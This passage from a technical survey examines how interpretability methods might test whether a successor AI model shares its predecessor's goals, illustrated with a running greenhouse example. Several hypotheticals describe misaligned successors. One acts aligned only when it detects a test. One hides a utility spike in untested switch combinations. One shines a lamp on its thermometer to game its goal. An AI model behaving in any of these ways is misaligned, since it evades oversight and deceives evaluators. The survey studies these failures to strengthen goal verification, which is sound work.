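The solution is to rotate the coordinates before swapping. Here 0.8 times the first activation minus 0.6 times the second equals G, and 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second equals W. In these coordinates the base is (1, 0) and the source is (2, 1). We copy the first coordinate to get (2, 0), rotate back, and obtain the activations in the last row of the table. In general, if Q is the rotation and D is a matrix that keeps the coordinates we want to copy and sets the others to zero, the new activations are

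h_new = Q⁻¹[(I − D)Q h_base + D Q h_source].

Distributed alignment search, which Atticus Geiger and others introduced, learns the rotation. It performs many interchanges and adjusts Q so that the network's outputs move closer to those the small causal model predicts, while the network's own weights stay fixed. The accuracy then comes from pairs of inputs that played no part in the training. (If the map can be more flexible than a rotation, a high score may mean much less, as the next section explains.)

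Mueller and colleagues found that this method generally beat the alternatives they tried. For example, they used it on multiple-choice science questions to look for a variable that records the position of the right answer. At the best layer, interchanges on that variable had the predicted effect 88% of the time in Google's language model Gemma-2 and 84% of the time in Meta's Llama-3.1.

The carry digit was harder to find. The best layer of Llama-3.1 scored only 65%, although the model answers 96% of the additions correctly. In Gemma-2 the best layer scored 35%, while simpler methods scored up to 44%. These models may not carry the one, or they may do it in a way that no rotation of a single layer can isolate. The score doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and a low score for a goal variable would be ambiguous in the same way.

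A high score can also be uninformative. Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, to add three numbers between 1 and 10, then tested several guesses about what the model had computed by each layer. They could locate each of the three numbers in the first four layers, but only the total by layer 11. In the layers between, the guess that the model had added the first two numbers was more accurate than the guesses about other pairs, but still only partly accurate.

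The hypothesis that a layer contains whatever determines the final total scored perfectly at every layer, because copying everything that affects the answer also copies the answer. Similarly, an experiment that copied everything relevant to a model's decision would succeed regardless of the model's goal.

Pîslar and colleagues addressed the partial matches by applying different causal models to different inputs. The combined model explained more inputs at any given accuracy. Comparing goals might also require different causal models for different inputs, since a network could pursue a target on some inputs and follow a fixed habit on others.

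### Moving information between two networks

So far we have compared one network with a small causal model. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) compares two networks directly. The method learns a rotation for each network (with an overall scaling) that puts the relevant information in matching coordinates. We can then take the target from the predecessor's rotated activations, put it into the successor's, and rotate back using the successor's matrix. If the predecessor's target is 2 and the successor then switches on both heaters on a cold night, the successor has used that target correctly.

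Grant trains the rotations on swaps in both directions between the networks and on swaps within each network. The within-network swaps discourage the rotations from copying irrelevant activity. Grant always reports the score of the worst direction, which makes the comparison symmetric, as we would want for a relation like "has the same goal".

Most of the experiments use small networks that count. In the basic task, a network sees between 1 and 20 symbols, then a trigger, and must produce the same number of responses. Other networks learned to produce that number modulo 4, or rounded to the nearest multiple of 3. All of them were more than 99.99% accurate. The main results were:

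- Two recurrent networks, which process a sequence one symbol at a time and keep a running state, could exchange their states successfully when they had learned the basic task from different random starting points.
- A recurrent network and a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, could not. The transformer counts the symbols again at every step, so overwriting its activations at one step doesn't change the count it uses later.
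- Networks trained on different tasks each contained a count, according to distributed alignment search, but the count did not carry over well from one to another.

The second and third results show that transferring a variable between two networks can fail even if they behave identically on a task or both contain the variable. So when we compare goals, a failed transfer between a predecessor and its successor might only mean that they store the same target differently. Grant also describes a version that intervenes at every step up to a chosen point, which should help with networks that recompute values.

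A further experiment, with networks that do arithmetic, shows that a number's role in the computation matters. The count in a counting network matched the number of operations an arithmetic network still had to perform, but it matched the running total less well. Using only running totals from 1 to 10, the same range as the number of operations, improved the match, but it was still weaker than the match with the number of operations.

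Grant compares the method with two alternatives. The first measures the correlation between two networks' activations without intervening on them. Two standard measures of this kind gave the recurrent network and the transformer higher similarity than one would expect from the failed exchanges. The second, model stitching, learns a map from one network's activations to another's and replaces the second network's activations entirely. Stitching worked almost perfectly even when it could pass only two dimensions of information, while the shared-space method needed about four. Grant explains that stitching can use activity that does not affect the first network's behaviour, and that it needs only one usable state for each response. This makes stitching a weaker test of whether two networks work in the same way.

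Grant comes closest to comparing goals in an experiment on toxic language. Grant fine-tuned copies of a small DeepSeek model on either toxic or nontoxic text, then tested whether one copy could continue text from another copy's activations. Transferring activations worked better between toxic models than between toxic and nontoxic ones, but for the nontoxic models there was no significant difference. Grant suggests we could compare a new model with models already known to be safe or unsafe.

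This experiment did not compare goals. It transferred everything relevant to the next words, not a separate variable for toxicity. The "toxic" training data also included any answer that human raters had liked less than an alternative. And a model might write toxic text because it predicts that such text comes next, rather than because it prefers certain outcomes.

### Comparing methods without naming them

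All these experiments require someone to propose a variable first. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to avoid this by asking whether two networks use the same algorithm, without saying what the algorithm is. They treat two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Nobody can list every such network, so researchers make variants of each network by altering parts that don't matter for the task. They then measure how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into another's. If a network is always closer to its own variant than to the other network, the score is 0. If it is closer to its own variant only half the time, this method can't distinguish the two networks, and the score is 1.

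To check the method, Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two look for duplicates. They made 100 networks for each algorithm. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high, pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting algorithm and one duplicate-finding algorithm averaged 0.01.

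Sun and Toneva also applied the method to existing language models, using the well-studied task of completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier researchers had found that the GPT-2 models do this in one way and the Pythia models in another. Average scores within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92, compared with 0.13 between families. However, two of the Pythia models scored higher than expected against GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva are not sure why.

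This approach is attractive for AI models whose concepts we can't guess, but it compares how networks compute something, not what they value. Suppose two networks predict temperatures in the same way, and one stores the utility u of each temperature where the other stores −u. A linear map turns u into −u exactly, so their activations would look equivalent. Sun and Toneva's guarantees assume that the two networks give similar outputs on the task. A network with the opposite goal would not do this if the task gave it a real choice, so we would have to notice the difference from its choices.

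### Experiments on goals and plans

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studies agents that cross a grid to reach a goal. One experiment, on OpenAI's open-weight language model GPT-OSS-20B, copies activations into one run from another in which the goal or the agent is somewhere else, and checks whether the model's next move changes. It uses only cases where the model moves optimally in both runs and no move is optimal in both, so confusion about the grid can't be mistaken for a change of goal.

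The paper also decodes a map of the grid from the agent's activations. On 7-by-7 grids, 86.6% of the moves that looked wrong on the decoded map were right on the real grid, compared with 61.1% on 15-by-15 grids. The paper attributes the decline to the agent's greater uncertainty about larger grids. The high figures also suggest that the agent uses information that the decoder misses. If so, judging the agent's goal by the decoded map would make the agent look less competent than it is, or make it seem to have a different goal.

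*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) goes further in changing behaviour. The agent pushes boxes around a grid. The researchers found directions in its activations that represent its planned moves, including one for never stepping on a given square. They added this "never" direction to the squares on a short route and a direction of travel to the start of a longer one. The agent then took the longer route, and the intervention succeeded at every layer. This is good evidence that the agent has an internal plan that guides its actions over a whole episode, but the intervention changed the agent's route, not its goal.

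We may be able to read a variable from a network's activations without being able to change it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) examines how firmly a language model has settled on its next action, using activations from the last few words of its reasoning. A decoder's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.771 with the true values, compared with 0.644 for estimates based on the length of the text. None of the interventions reliably steered the model towards a chosen action, not even transplanting activations from a run in which it preferred that action. The paper notes that these failures don't prove the activations have no causal role.

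| Variable | Studied by | Moved between networks? | Resemblance to a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry digit | Mueller and colleagues | no | none |
| Count of symbols | Grant | yes | slight, since it fixes how many responses to give |
| Everything relevant to the next words | Grant | yes | slight, since it includes a tendency to toxic text |
| Whole algorithm for a task | Sun and Toneva | compared only | none |
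| Position of the goal on a grid | *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation* | no | strong, but the environment sets it |
| Planned route | *Interpreting Emergent Planning* | no | a means to a goal |
| Commitment to an action | *The belief-action gap* | no | none, since it measures firmness and not preference |

None of these experiments transfers a goal from one model to another. Some transfer counts or text between networks, while those that study goals and plans do so within a single agent.

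### Activations the network never produces

An interchange can put a network into a state that no real input would cause. If our gardener asks for a hot greenhouse only on warm days, a target of 2 never occurs naturally with an outdoor warmth of 0, but our example interchange creates that combination.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that unnatural activations are hard to avoid. If natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of a point on its right edge with the second coordinate of a point on its top edge gives a point about 1.41 from the centre, outside the disc. They prove that something similar happens for nearly every shape if we try enough swaps. They also found unnatural activations in practice with three common methods, including a version of distributed alignment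 search.

Some of these departures are harmless because the rest of the network ignores them, but others can make a wrong hypothesis look right. In one of their constructed examples, a network outputs "A" if the sum of three units is above zero, and the third unit is always silent for natural inputs. They took an input of class B and added the average difference between the activations for A and for B. The output changed to A, but the whole sum came from the third unit. The experiment seems to show how the network recognises A, but the network never uses the third unit to recognise natural inputs.

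The damage can also stay hidden. When Grant and colleagues extended this network, the altered input still gave A in some contexts. But once a separate context signal passed 0.75, the output changed to a third class, C. Without the alteration, a signal below 1 would never cause that output. If we moved a predecessor's target into its successor and saw the expected behaviour in every test, the successor might still behave strangely in a context we hadn't tried.

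Their remedy is to penalise unnatural activations when learning the rotation. For each interchange, the penalty pulls the altered activations towards the average for natural inputs that already have the combination of values the swap should produce. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty made the activations more natural with no loss of accuracy. In an artificial task, the penalty cut the distance from natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. Rotations learned this way also worked better on a part of the task left out of their training.

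This can't help when the combination never occurs, as with the gardener who wants heat only on warm days, because there are no natural inputs to average. Grant and colleagues also admit that smaller departures don't rule out hidden pathways, and that they have no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones. They recommend reporting how far activations depart from the natural range and repeating the tests in different contexts. Both seem especially important when activations come from another network.

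Grant introduced the same penalty for cases where we can record one network's activations but can't intervene on them, as with an animal's brain. It improved transfers into that network compared with learning from the other network's behaviour alone. An outside auditor with only recordings from a predecessor would be in a similar position, but would still need access to the predecessor to check the result.

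### How sure can we be of the score?

Suppose a tester performs 200 interchanges between two models and 190 turn out as predicted. The estimated accuracy is 95%. Under a standard bound that makes no assumptions about how the results vary, the tester needs 738 random interchanges to be 95% sure that the estimate is within 5 percentage points of the true accuracy, and about 18,400 to be equally sure that it is within 1 point.

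Even these numbers are valid only if the tester fixed the sample size in advance. In practice, people look at the results as they come in, stop when they like what they see, and concentrate on cases that look suspicious, so the usual guarantees no longer hold. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) adapts statistical methods that allow for this.

The tester states which inputs and interventions the claim covers, then computes a range that has a 95% chance of containing the true accuracy at every stage of the test. One way to compute this range is to imagine, for each possible value of the accuracy, a gambler who bets against it. If the gambler's money ever reaches 20 times the original stake, the tester can rule that value out.

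Asiaee weights the results so that testers can search for failures. If a tester tries one kind of swap five times as often as it occurs under the declared distribution, each result from that kind of swap counts a fifth as much. The tester must still draw some swaps from the declared distribution, so that no single result gets a huge weight.

Asiaee tried this on a network that recognises handwritten digits and several simplified versions of it. The best version kept half of the 512 units in one layer. When each remaining unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, this version agreed with the original network 99% of the time, and 64 tests were enough to certify an accuracy of at least 90%, compared with 1,141 using the simpler bound. But when each unit had a 50% chance of being swapped, the same version agreed only 69% of the time, so an accuracy figure means little unless we know which interventions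 it covers.

Searching for failures roughly doubled the number of tests needed to certify that network, but was better at finding failures where they existed. The extra tests may be worthwhile when comparing goals, because the guarantee covers only average accuracy, not the particular actions a successor would choose. Asiaee also stresses that the method certifies a score but can't establish whether the score measures the right thing.

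### From targets to utilities

In the greenhouse interchange, the target came from the gardener's instructions. A successful swap shows that the network follows such instructions, but a successor with quite different aims might follow them too. The successor's own utility function would stay the same across inputs, so swapping activations between two inputs would not change it.

What does vary is the outcome an agent is considering and how highly it values that outcome. An experiment on goals could therefore look for those variables in both networks. The following design puts together methods from this section, and nobody seems to have tried it:

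- **Outcomes.** Find the activations in each network that stand for a predicted result, such as tonight's temperature, and learn a shared space for them. This supplies the state map τ.
- **Effects of actions.** Change the action that a network is considering, and check that its predicted temperature changes as the causal model says. Do the same in the other network with the translated action.
- **Utility.** Find the activations that stand for the value of an option. If we give a cold greenhouse the value that belongs to a mild one, the network should start choosing the cold greenhouse.

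We would then compare the values across networks by finding the gambles to which each network assigns exactly the same value as a hot greenhouse. These gambles don't depend on how the network stores the value. Raw activations are unsuitable for the comparison because a network could store utility on a curved scale, with values of 0, 0.4 and 1 appearing as 0, 0.16 and 1.

The comparison depends on the network having a separate variable for value, which many networks may lack. An actor-critic system would be a sensible starting point, because its critic already outputs a value. Researchers could train one network to maximise u and others to maximise 20u + 10, −u, and a utility that gives heat 0.6 instead of 0.4. They would know in advance which pairs should pass, so they could measure how often the comparison is right before anyone relied on it for a real successor.

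## Can two models with different goals pass the test?

Passing the test is evidence of a shared goal only if models with different goals would usually fail. So far we have mostly assumed a sensible state map τ. In practice a tester has to find one, often by training it until the two networks agree, and a flexible enough map can make almost any two networks agree.

### Maps that store the answers

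Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a version of this for a network and a small causal model. If testers may use any alignment map that loses no information, they can make every interchange intervention give the output that the causal model predicts. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as texts and digital images can.
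- Different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would lead to it.
- The network has room for each variable of the causal model, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
- The network gives the same outputs as the causal model when nobody intervenes.

We can illustrate the proof with the greenhouse network from the previous section, which reads a target and the outdoor warmth and has six possible inputs. We number the inputs 1 to 6 and rewrite the activations so that two coordinates each contain the input's number. The first is supposed to hold the variable we are looking for, and the second is spare. Without interventions, the only pairs that occur are (1, 1), (2, 2) and so on up to (6, 6).

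Suppose we copy the first coordinate from input 5 into a run on input 2. The result is (5, 2), which no input produces. The alignment map has to turn this pair back into activations, and we can choose activations that give whatever output our causal model predicts. There are 30 mixed pairs, so the map works as a lookup table with 30 entries. A map built this way would score 100% with a causal model that contains a variable for the target, and also with one that contains a variable for whether the target is odd. The argument extends to infinitely many inputs because there are still far more possible activations than inputs.

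A lookup table of this kind might be impossible to find by training, so Sutter and colleagues trained three kinds of map. The identity map assigns variables to single units. The linear map is a rotation, as in distributed alignment search. The non-linear map is a neural network that can also be run backwards.

Their first task gives a small network four objects. The network has to say whether "the first two are the same" and "the last two are the same" are both true or both false. The identity map generally did worst. Rotations located the two comparisons in the early layers, but their accuracy fell substantially in the third. Non-linear maps did almost perfectly in every layer, so the apparent discovery about where the network keeps the comparisons vanished. The most complex maps also scored over 80% on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. (One causal model, in which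 the network copies the first object, stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map. Sutter and colleagues think their non-linear map was too small for it.)

They then used Pythia language models and the task of completing a sentence with the right person's name. The causal model had a variable for the order in which the names appear. Using non-linear maps, they found this variable almost perfectly in untrained models of every size they tried. The theorem doesn't cover these cases, because it assumes the network can do the task.

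If we allow a map this flexible between a predecessor and its successor, we could "find" the predecessor's utility in a successor that has nothing like it. High interchange accuracy could then come from the map, so it would be very weak evidence about the successor.

### One small network with 45,000 explanations

Even without such powerful maps, a network can fit many descriptions. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to do this. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that not both are. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and accept either.

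The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to search exhaustively. They found 85 parts of it that compute XOR perfectly on their own. The units in each part could be consistently read as logic gates in about 536 ways on average, giving 45,543 explanations in total. They also looked for places in the network where either of two candidate algorithms might be running, and found 159 placements with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

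Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of readings from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but the reduction levelled off after four tasks.

Méloux and colleagues discuss accepting several explanations as long as each lets us predict and control the network. That works for comparing goals if all the explanations imply the same utility. If a hundred placements of a utility variable all imply that the network prefers a mild greenhouse to a hot one, we don't need to choose among the placements. But if some imply that it prefers the hot one, we should report how the test's result varies across all the maps that fit, not just the result for the best-scoring one.

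### Swapping warm and cold

The count leaves out explanations that differ only by swapping 0 and 1. This is reasonable for logic gates, but when the explanations describe goals, such a swap can reverse the test's result.

Suppose a greenhouse is warm when the heating is on and cold when the heating is off, and each outcome is equally likely overnight. The predecessor values warm at 1 and cold at 0. The successor has the same causal model but values warm at 0 and cold at 1. Let τ translate "on" as "off" and "warm" as "cold", and vice versa.

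| Successor's action | Result | Result after translation | Translated action | Predecessor's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heating on | warm | cold | heating off | cold |
| heating off | cold | warm | heating on | warm |
| nothing | warm or cold, 1/2 each | cold or warm, 1/2 each | nothing | warm or cold, 1/2 each |

The two routes agree in every row, so the transformation is exact. The pullback u∘τ gives the successor's warm outcome u(cold) = 0 and its cold outcome u(warm) = 1. These are the successor's own values, so it passes with a = 1 and b = 0. Yet one model would heat the greenhouse and the other would let it freeze. (The bandit with swapped labels used the same trick to make matching rewards look opposed.)

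Stricter definitions of abstraction don't stop two models with different goals from passing the test. This τ is a constructive abstraction, because it computes each of the predecessor's variables from a separate variable in the successor's model.

Our main greenhouse example has the same weakness, and we avoided it only by choosing τ sensibly. The three dial positions are equally likely and the temperature always equals the dial position, so we can rename the positions in any of six ways, rename the temperatures to match, and get an exact transformation each time. One of the six maps cold to mild, mild to hot and hot to cold, which makes the pullback 1 for cold, 0.4 for mild and 0 for hot. A successor with those values would pass the test but never switch on a heater.

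If the predecessor assigned different probabilities to the three positions, "do nothing" would rule out every renaming except the correct one. But it would be odd to rely on the gardener's habits to establish the successor's goal.

### Restricting the map

The simplest remedy for lookup tables is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the linear map's accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task, while an eight-layer non-linear map scored almost perfectly from the start of training. They find this suggestive but admit they can't formally justify preferring linear maps. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network did on the task, so even a rotation may itself learn part of the task.

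If we allow only simple maps, we miss anything the network stores in a more complicated way. For example, Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. More complex maps could find such variables, but they might also find variables that aren't there. This is the dilemma in the paper's title, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled limit on how complex the maps should be.

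Simple maps also allow some swaps. If a network stores the three temperatures as 0, 1 and 2, requiring the map to be linear (with a constant) rules out four of the six renamings. It still allows the one that exchanges hot and cold, because that renaming sends each temperature T to 2 − T.

Another safeguard is to test the map on interventions that differ in kind from those used to train it. In the experiments above, the maps succeeded on new test examples even with untrained networks. But when Sutter and colleagues used one set of names for training and a completely different set for testing, accuracy was low. In our greenhouse, we could fit the map on autumn nights and test it in spring. However, a correct map may also fail in spring if the network stores its variables differently then. A swap of warm and cold would still pass, because it is just as consistent in spring.

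We could also fix τ using only the two causal models, before anyone looks at the utilities, so that the tester can't pick a map that makes the goals agree. But more than one map may fit the causal models. If we picked one of the greenhouse's six exact maps at random, the successor that prefers cold would pass one time in six, and a successor with exactly the predecessor's goal would fail five times in six.

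To choose between maps that fit equally well, we need something that both models share, most obviously their observations. We could give both models the same thermometer readings on the same nights and require τ to match up their states night by night. A map that swapped warm and cold would then fail, because it would translate a night that both models register as cold into a warm one. De Blanc used this idea in the corridor example by keeping the sensor readings fixed. This approach requires access to both models and inputs that both can take, and it doesn't help with concepts that no observation bears on.

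### Which differences between networks can we ignore?

Two networks with the same concepts will usually store them in different coordinates, so a good restriction on maps must allow harmless differences. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) works out which differences are harmless for constructive abstractions, assuming that each concept has its own block of coordinates and that interventions act on whole blocks.

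They prove that two kinds of change preserve every constructive abstraction built on those blocks. We can rewrite the coordinates inside each block in any way that loses no information, then move them to new positions, as long as we keep track of which ones belong to which concept. Any other lossless rewriting breaks at least one such abstraction.

To see what goes wrong otherwise, suppose we treat the two heaters as separate concepts, and a network stores the state of the second heater and whether the two heaters differ. No information is lost, since we can work out the first heater's state from these two facts. But to switch off the first heater while leaving the second alone, we have to set "differ" to yes if the second heater is on and to no if it is off, so the intervention no longer sets a variable to a fixed value. We also need both coordinates to read off the first heater's state,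 so the two heaters no longer have separate blocks.

A rewriting that mixes blocks can still preserve a particular abstraction. Zaghw and colleagues give an example in which the coarse model records only whether two binary variables differ. If the rewriting flips both whenever a third variable is on, they still differ exactly when they did before. So it is informative when an abstraction fails after mixing, but mixing alone doesn't show that two networks have different concepts.

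This result supports restricting alignment maps to a class broader than rotations but narrower than all maps. A map may be arbitrarily nonlinear within a block, but it shouldn't mix blocks. The lookup table above would fail the test if the tester had fixed the blocks in advance, because each of its two coordinates contains the whole input.

It doesn't solve the problem of swapped outcomes, because exchanging hot and cold rewrites the temperature block without losing information. Zaghw and colleagues also prove that if two abstractions merge the same states, after allowing for the change of coordinates, they can differ only in how they label the merged groups. The causal structure can therefore determine which states belong together, but a utility also depends on the labels.

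They tried the idea on autoencoders, networks that compress data and then reconstruct it. They trained one reference network and ten others on artificial data with two known concepts, and kept the four of those ten that reconstructed the data well. They then changed a concept in the reference network, translated the edit into each of the four, and compared the output with what the change should have produced. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always guessing the average, the errors were at most 0.012. Reconstruction without any edit had an error of about 0.008.

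They fitted the maps between networks on codes for the same observations, which is the safeguard against swaps described above. But they used known concept values to identify each block of the reference network. The theorem covers only exact abstractions between deterministic models and assumes the blocks are already known. For a trained successor, finding the blocks would take most of the effort.

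### Interventions nobody tried

Now suppose that the map is right. Two utilities can still agree on every intervention in the test and differ elsewhere.

In a hypothetical greenhouse, ten switches control heaters, lamps, pumps, vents and valves. The predecessor's utility always lies between 0 and 1. The successor's utility is the same, except that it is 5 higher when one particular pump, the fertiliser valve and the night lamp are all on. A tester tries all 56 settings with at most two switches on, and the utilities agree on every one. Once the successor controls the switches, it will turn on those three together, whatever happens to the plants.

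A tester using random settings would catch this quickly, because one in eight of them has all three switches on. With 23 random settings, the tester has a 95% chance of trying the combination. But if the exception needed ten particular switches to be on, the tester would need about 3,100 random settings for the same chance, and if it needed twenty, about 3.1 million. As with the two air conditioners, the successor would choose the combination on purpose.

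We could find the exception by reading the successor's utility at every outcome, but for a trained network we usually know only the choices it made in the cases we tried.

More tests won't reveal a difference in goals that depends on a variable testers can't change. Suppose the successor has the predecessor's utility whenever it classifies its situation as a test, and otherwise its utility rises with the greenhouse's temperature. If it classifies every test correctly, it will match the predecessor in all of them. We could try to make the tests indistinguishable from ordinary use. Or we could change the variable inside the network, by finding the activations that represent "this is a test" and setting them to "no" during a test. But we would have to know that the variable exists, and the intervention might put the network in a state that never occurs naturally.

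### Agreement about interventions but not about actions

The test can also mislead when both causal models cover every intervention on the list. Suppose the predecessor's temperature variable T' stands for the air temperature, while the successor's T stands for the thermometer reading. As long as people only operate the heaters, the two are always equal. The causal models match and the successor's utility is 20(u∘τ) + 10, so the successor passes.

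Then the successor discovers that it can shine a lamp on the thermometer. Its causal model represents this as do(T = 1), which is worth 30, and the test translates that as do(T' = 1). But the lamp barely warms the air, so the predecessor would have no reason to use it. The successor's goal is a certain thermometer reading, while the predecessor's is warm air. The test missed this difference because ω translates interventions in one model into interventions in the other, and an intervention in a model is not an action in the world.

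Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald examine this gap between actions and interventions in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025). A causal model predicts what will happen under do(B = 5), but someone also has to specify which real actions count as do(B = 5). They argue that people often leave this unstated, and that a natural way of specifying it makes causal models impossible to refute.

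They illustrate the problem with a conversation. Sofia believes that A causes B, so she predicts that A will keep its usual distribution if Omar sets B to 5. Omar does something that makes B equal to 5, but A becomes 1. Sofia tells him that he must have intervened on A as well. When he tries something else, A behaves as she predicted, and she declares that she was right. If we use the outcome to decide which actions count as the intervention, any causal model that fits passive observations will also fit every experiment.

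Someone could defend the AI model that had the greenhouse backwards in the same way. The model predicts that after we move the dial to 1, the weather will still determine the temperature. When the temperature reliably reaches 1, a defender can reply that we also changed the temperature, so the intervention was really do(H = 1, T' = 1), and the model predicts its result perfectly. A tester who discards failed interchanges as badly performed would make the same mistake.

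Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a rule for matching actions to interventions must be circular, like Sofia's, if it satisfies four conditions they consider desirable. They then examine five non-circular rules, each of which violates at least one of the conditions. So whether an experiment refutes a causal model always depends on assumptions about which actions count as interventions.

This suggests an extra requirement for comparing goals. Before the test begins, we should list physical actions and say which intervention each one counts as in each model. If an action counts as i in the successor's model, it should count as ω(i) in the predecessor's. The lamp violates this requirement because it sets T in the successor's model but doesn't set T' in the predecessor's. We would catch the violation only if someone thought to include the lamp in the list.

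A coarse model may be wrong about actions even if it is an exact abstraction of a fine model that is right about them. In the earlier greenhouse example where the second heater is twice as strong as the first, if the stated list has only three settings (neither heater, the first alone, and both), a coarse model that predicts 0, 1 and 3 for the three dial positions is exact.

If someone runs the second heater alone, users of the coarse model would naturally count this as do(H = 1) and expect a temperature of 1 instead of 2. The model doesn't represent which heater is running, so users can't tell from the model alone which actions it covers.

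### Failing because of a better belief

Two models that have the same goal can also fail the test. Suppose that running both heaters blows a fuse, which leaves the greenhouse cold. The successor has learned this, but the predecessor has not. Both models assign a value of 0 to cold, 1 to mild and 0.4 to hot.

If both heaters are switched on, the successor's model predicts a temperature of 0. This intervention translates to do(H = 2) in the predecessor's model, which predicts a temperature of 2. Because the predictions differ, interventional consistency fails and the successor fails the test, even though both models assign the same value to every temperature.

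The failure reflects a real difference in behaviour. Given a choice between both heaters and none, the predecessor prefers both, while the successor is indifferent. But a successor that had no information about the fuse and valued heat at 0 would be equally indifferent. To tell the two successors apart, we can offer heat by a route that doesn't involve the heaters, such as the vent to the boiler room.

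| | Value of switching on both heaters | Value of heat from the vent |
|---|---|---|
| Predecessor | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Successor that knows about the fuse | 0 | 0.4 |
| Successor that dislikes heat | 0 | 0 |

The vent sets the temperature directly, so beliefs about the heaters no longer matter. We still have to make sure the successor believes the vent works.

It therefore helps to report the two conditions of the test separately. The successor has probably changed its beliefs if only the causal models differ, or its goal if only the utilities differ. We can also correct the predecessor's model and run the test again. In this case we replace T' = H with a rule that gives 0 when H = 2. The causal models then match exactly, and the successor passes. The corrected test shows whether the predecessor would agree with its successor if it believed what the successor believes.

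The same approach works for beliefs about what happens when nobody intervenes. Suppose the successor has learned that the gardener leaves both heaters off on 60% of nights, one on for 20% and both on for 20%. With the original heaters and no faulty fuse, doing nothing is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.28 to it, so it prefers full heating, worth 0.4. The predecessor valued doing nothing at about 0.467 and preferred that to full heating, even though the two models have the same goal.

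A successor that wrongly believed in the fuse would also pass the corrected comparison, and it would then avoid full heating for no good reason. We should therefore check the new belief against the real greenhouse before we put it into the predecessor's model. In this case we can switch on both heaters. If a belief is too dangerous to test, we may have to accept that we don't know which model is right.

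Comparing goals is harder when a goal depends on a belief. Suppose the predecessor values a mild greenhouse most because it believes that plants grow best there, and the successor finds that they grow best in the heat. If the two causal models contain only the heaters and the temperature, they match perfectly, but the successor values heat most, so the test shows a change of goal. If we add the plants to both causal models, the test shows no change of goal, because the models differ on what makes plants grow and both AIs value growth.

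So how the test separates beliefs from goals depends on the choice of variables. To find out whether the plants belong in the comparison, we can give both models plants that grow equally well at any temperature. If both models stop favoring particular temperatures, their disagreement was about plants. If the successor still favors heat, then heat itself has become one of its goals.

Sometimes we can't correct the predecessor's model and keep its utility, because the correction removes the variable that the utility was about. Suppose the predecessor's goal was to minimise the draught reported by a sensor near the door, and the successor finds that the sensor was broken and there was never a draught. No outcome in the successor's model corresponds to more or less of what the predecessor was trying to avoid. Someone would have to decide what the predecessor should have wanted instead, perhaps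 by asking the gardener why draughts mattered, before we could say whether the successor wants the same thing.
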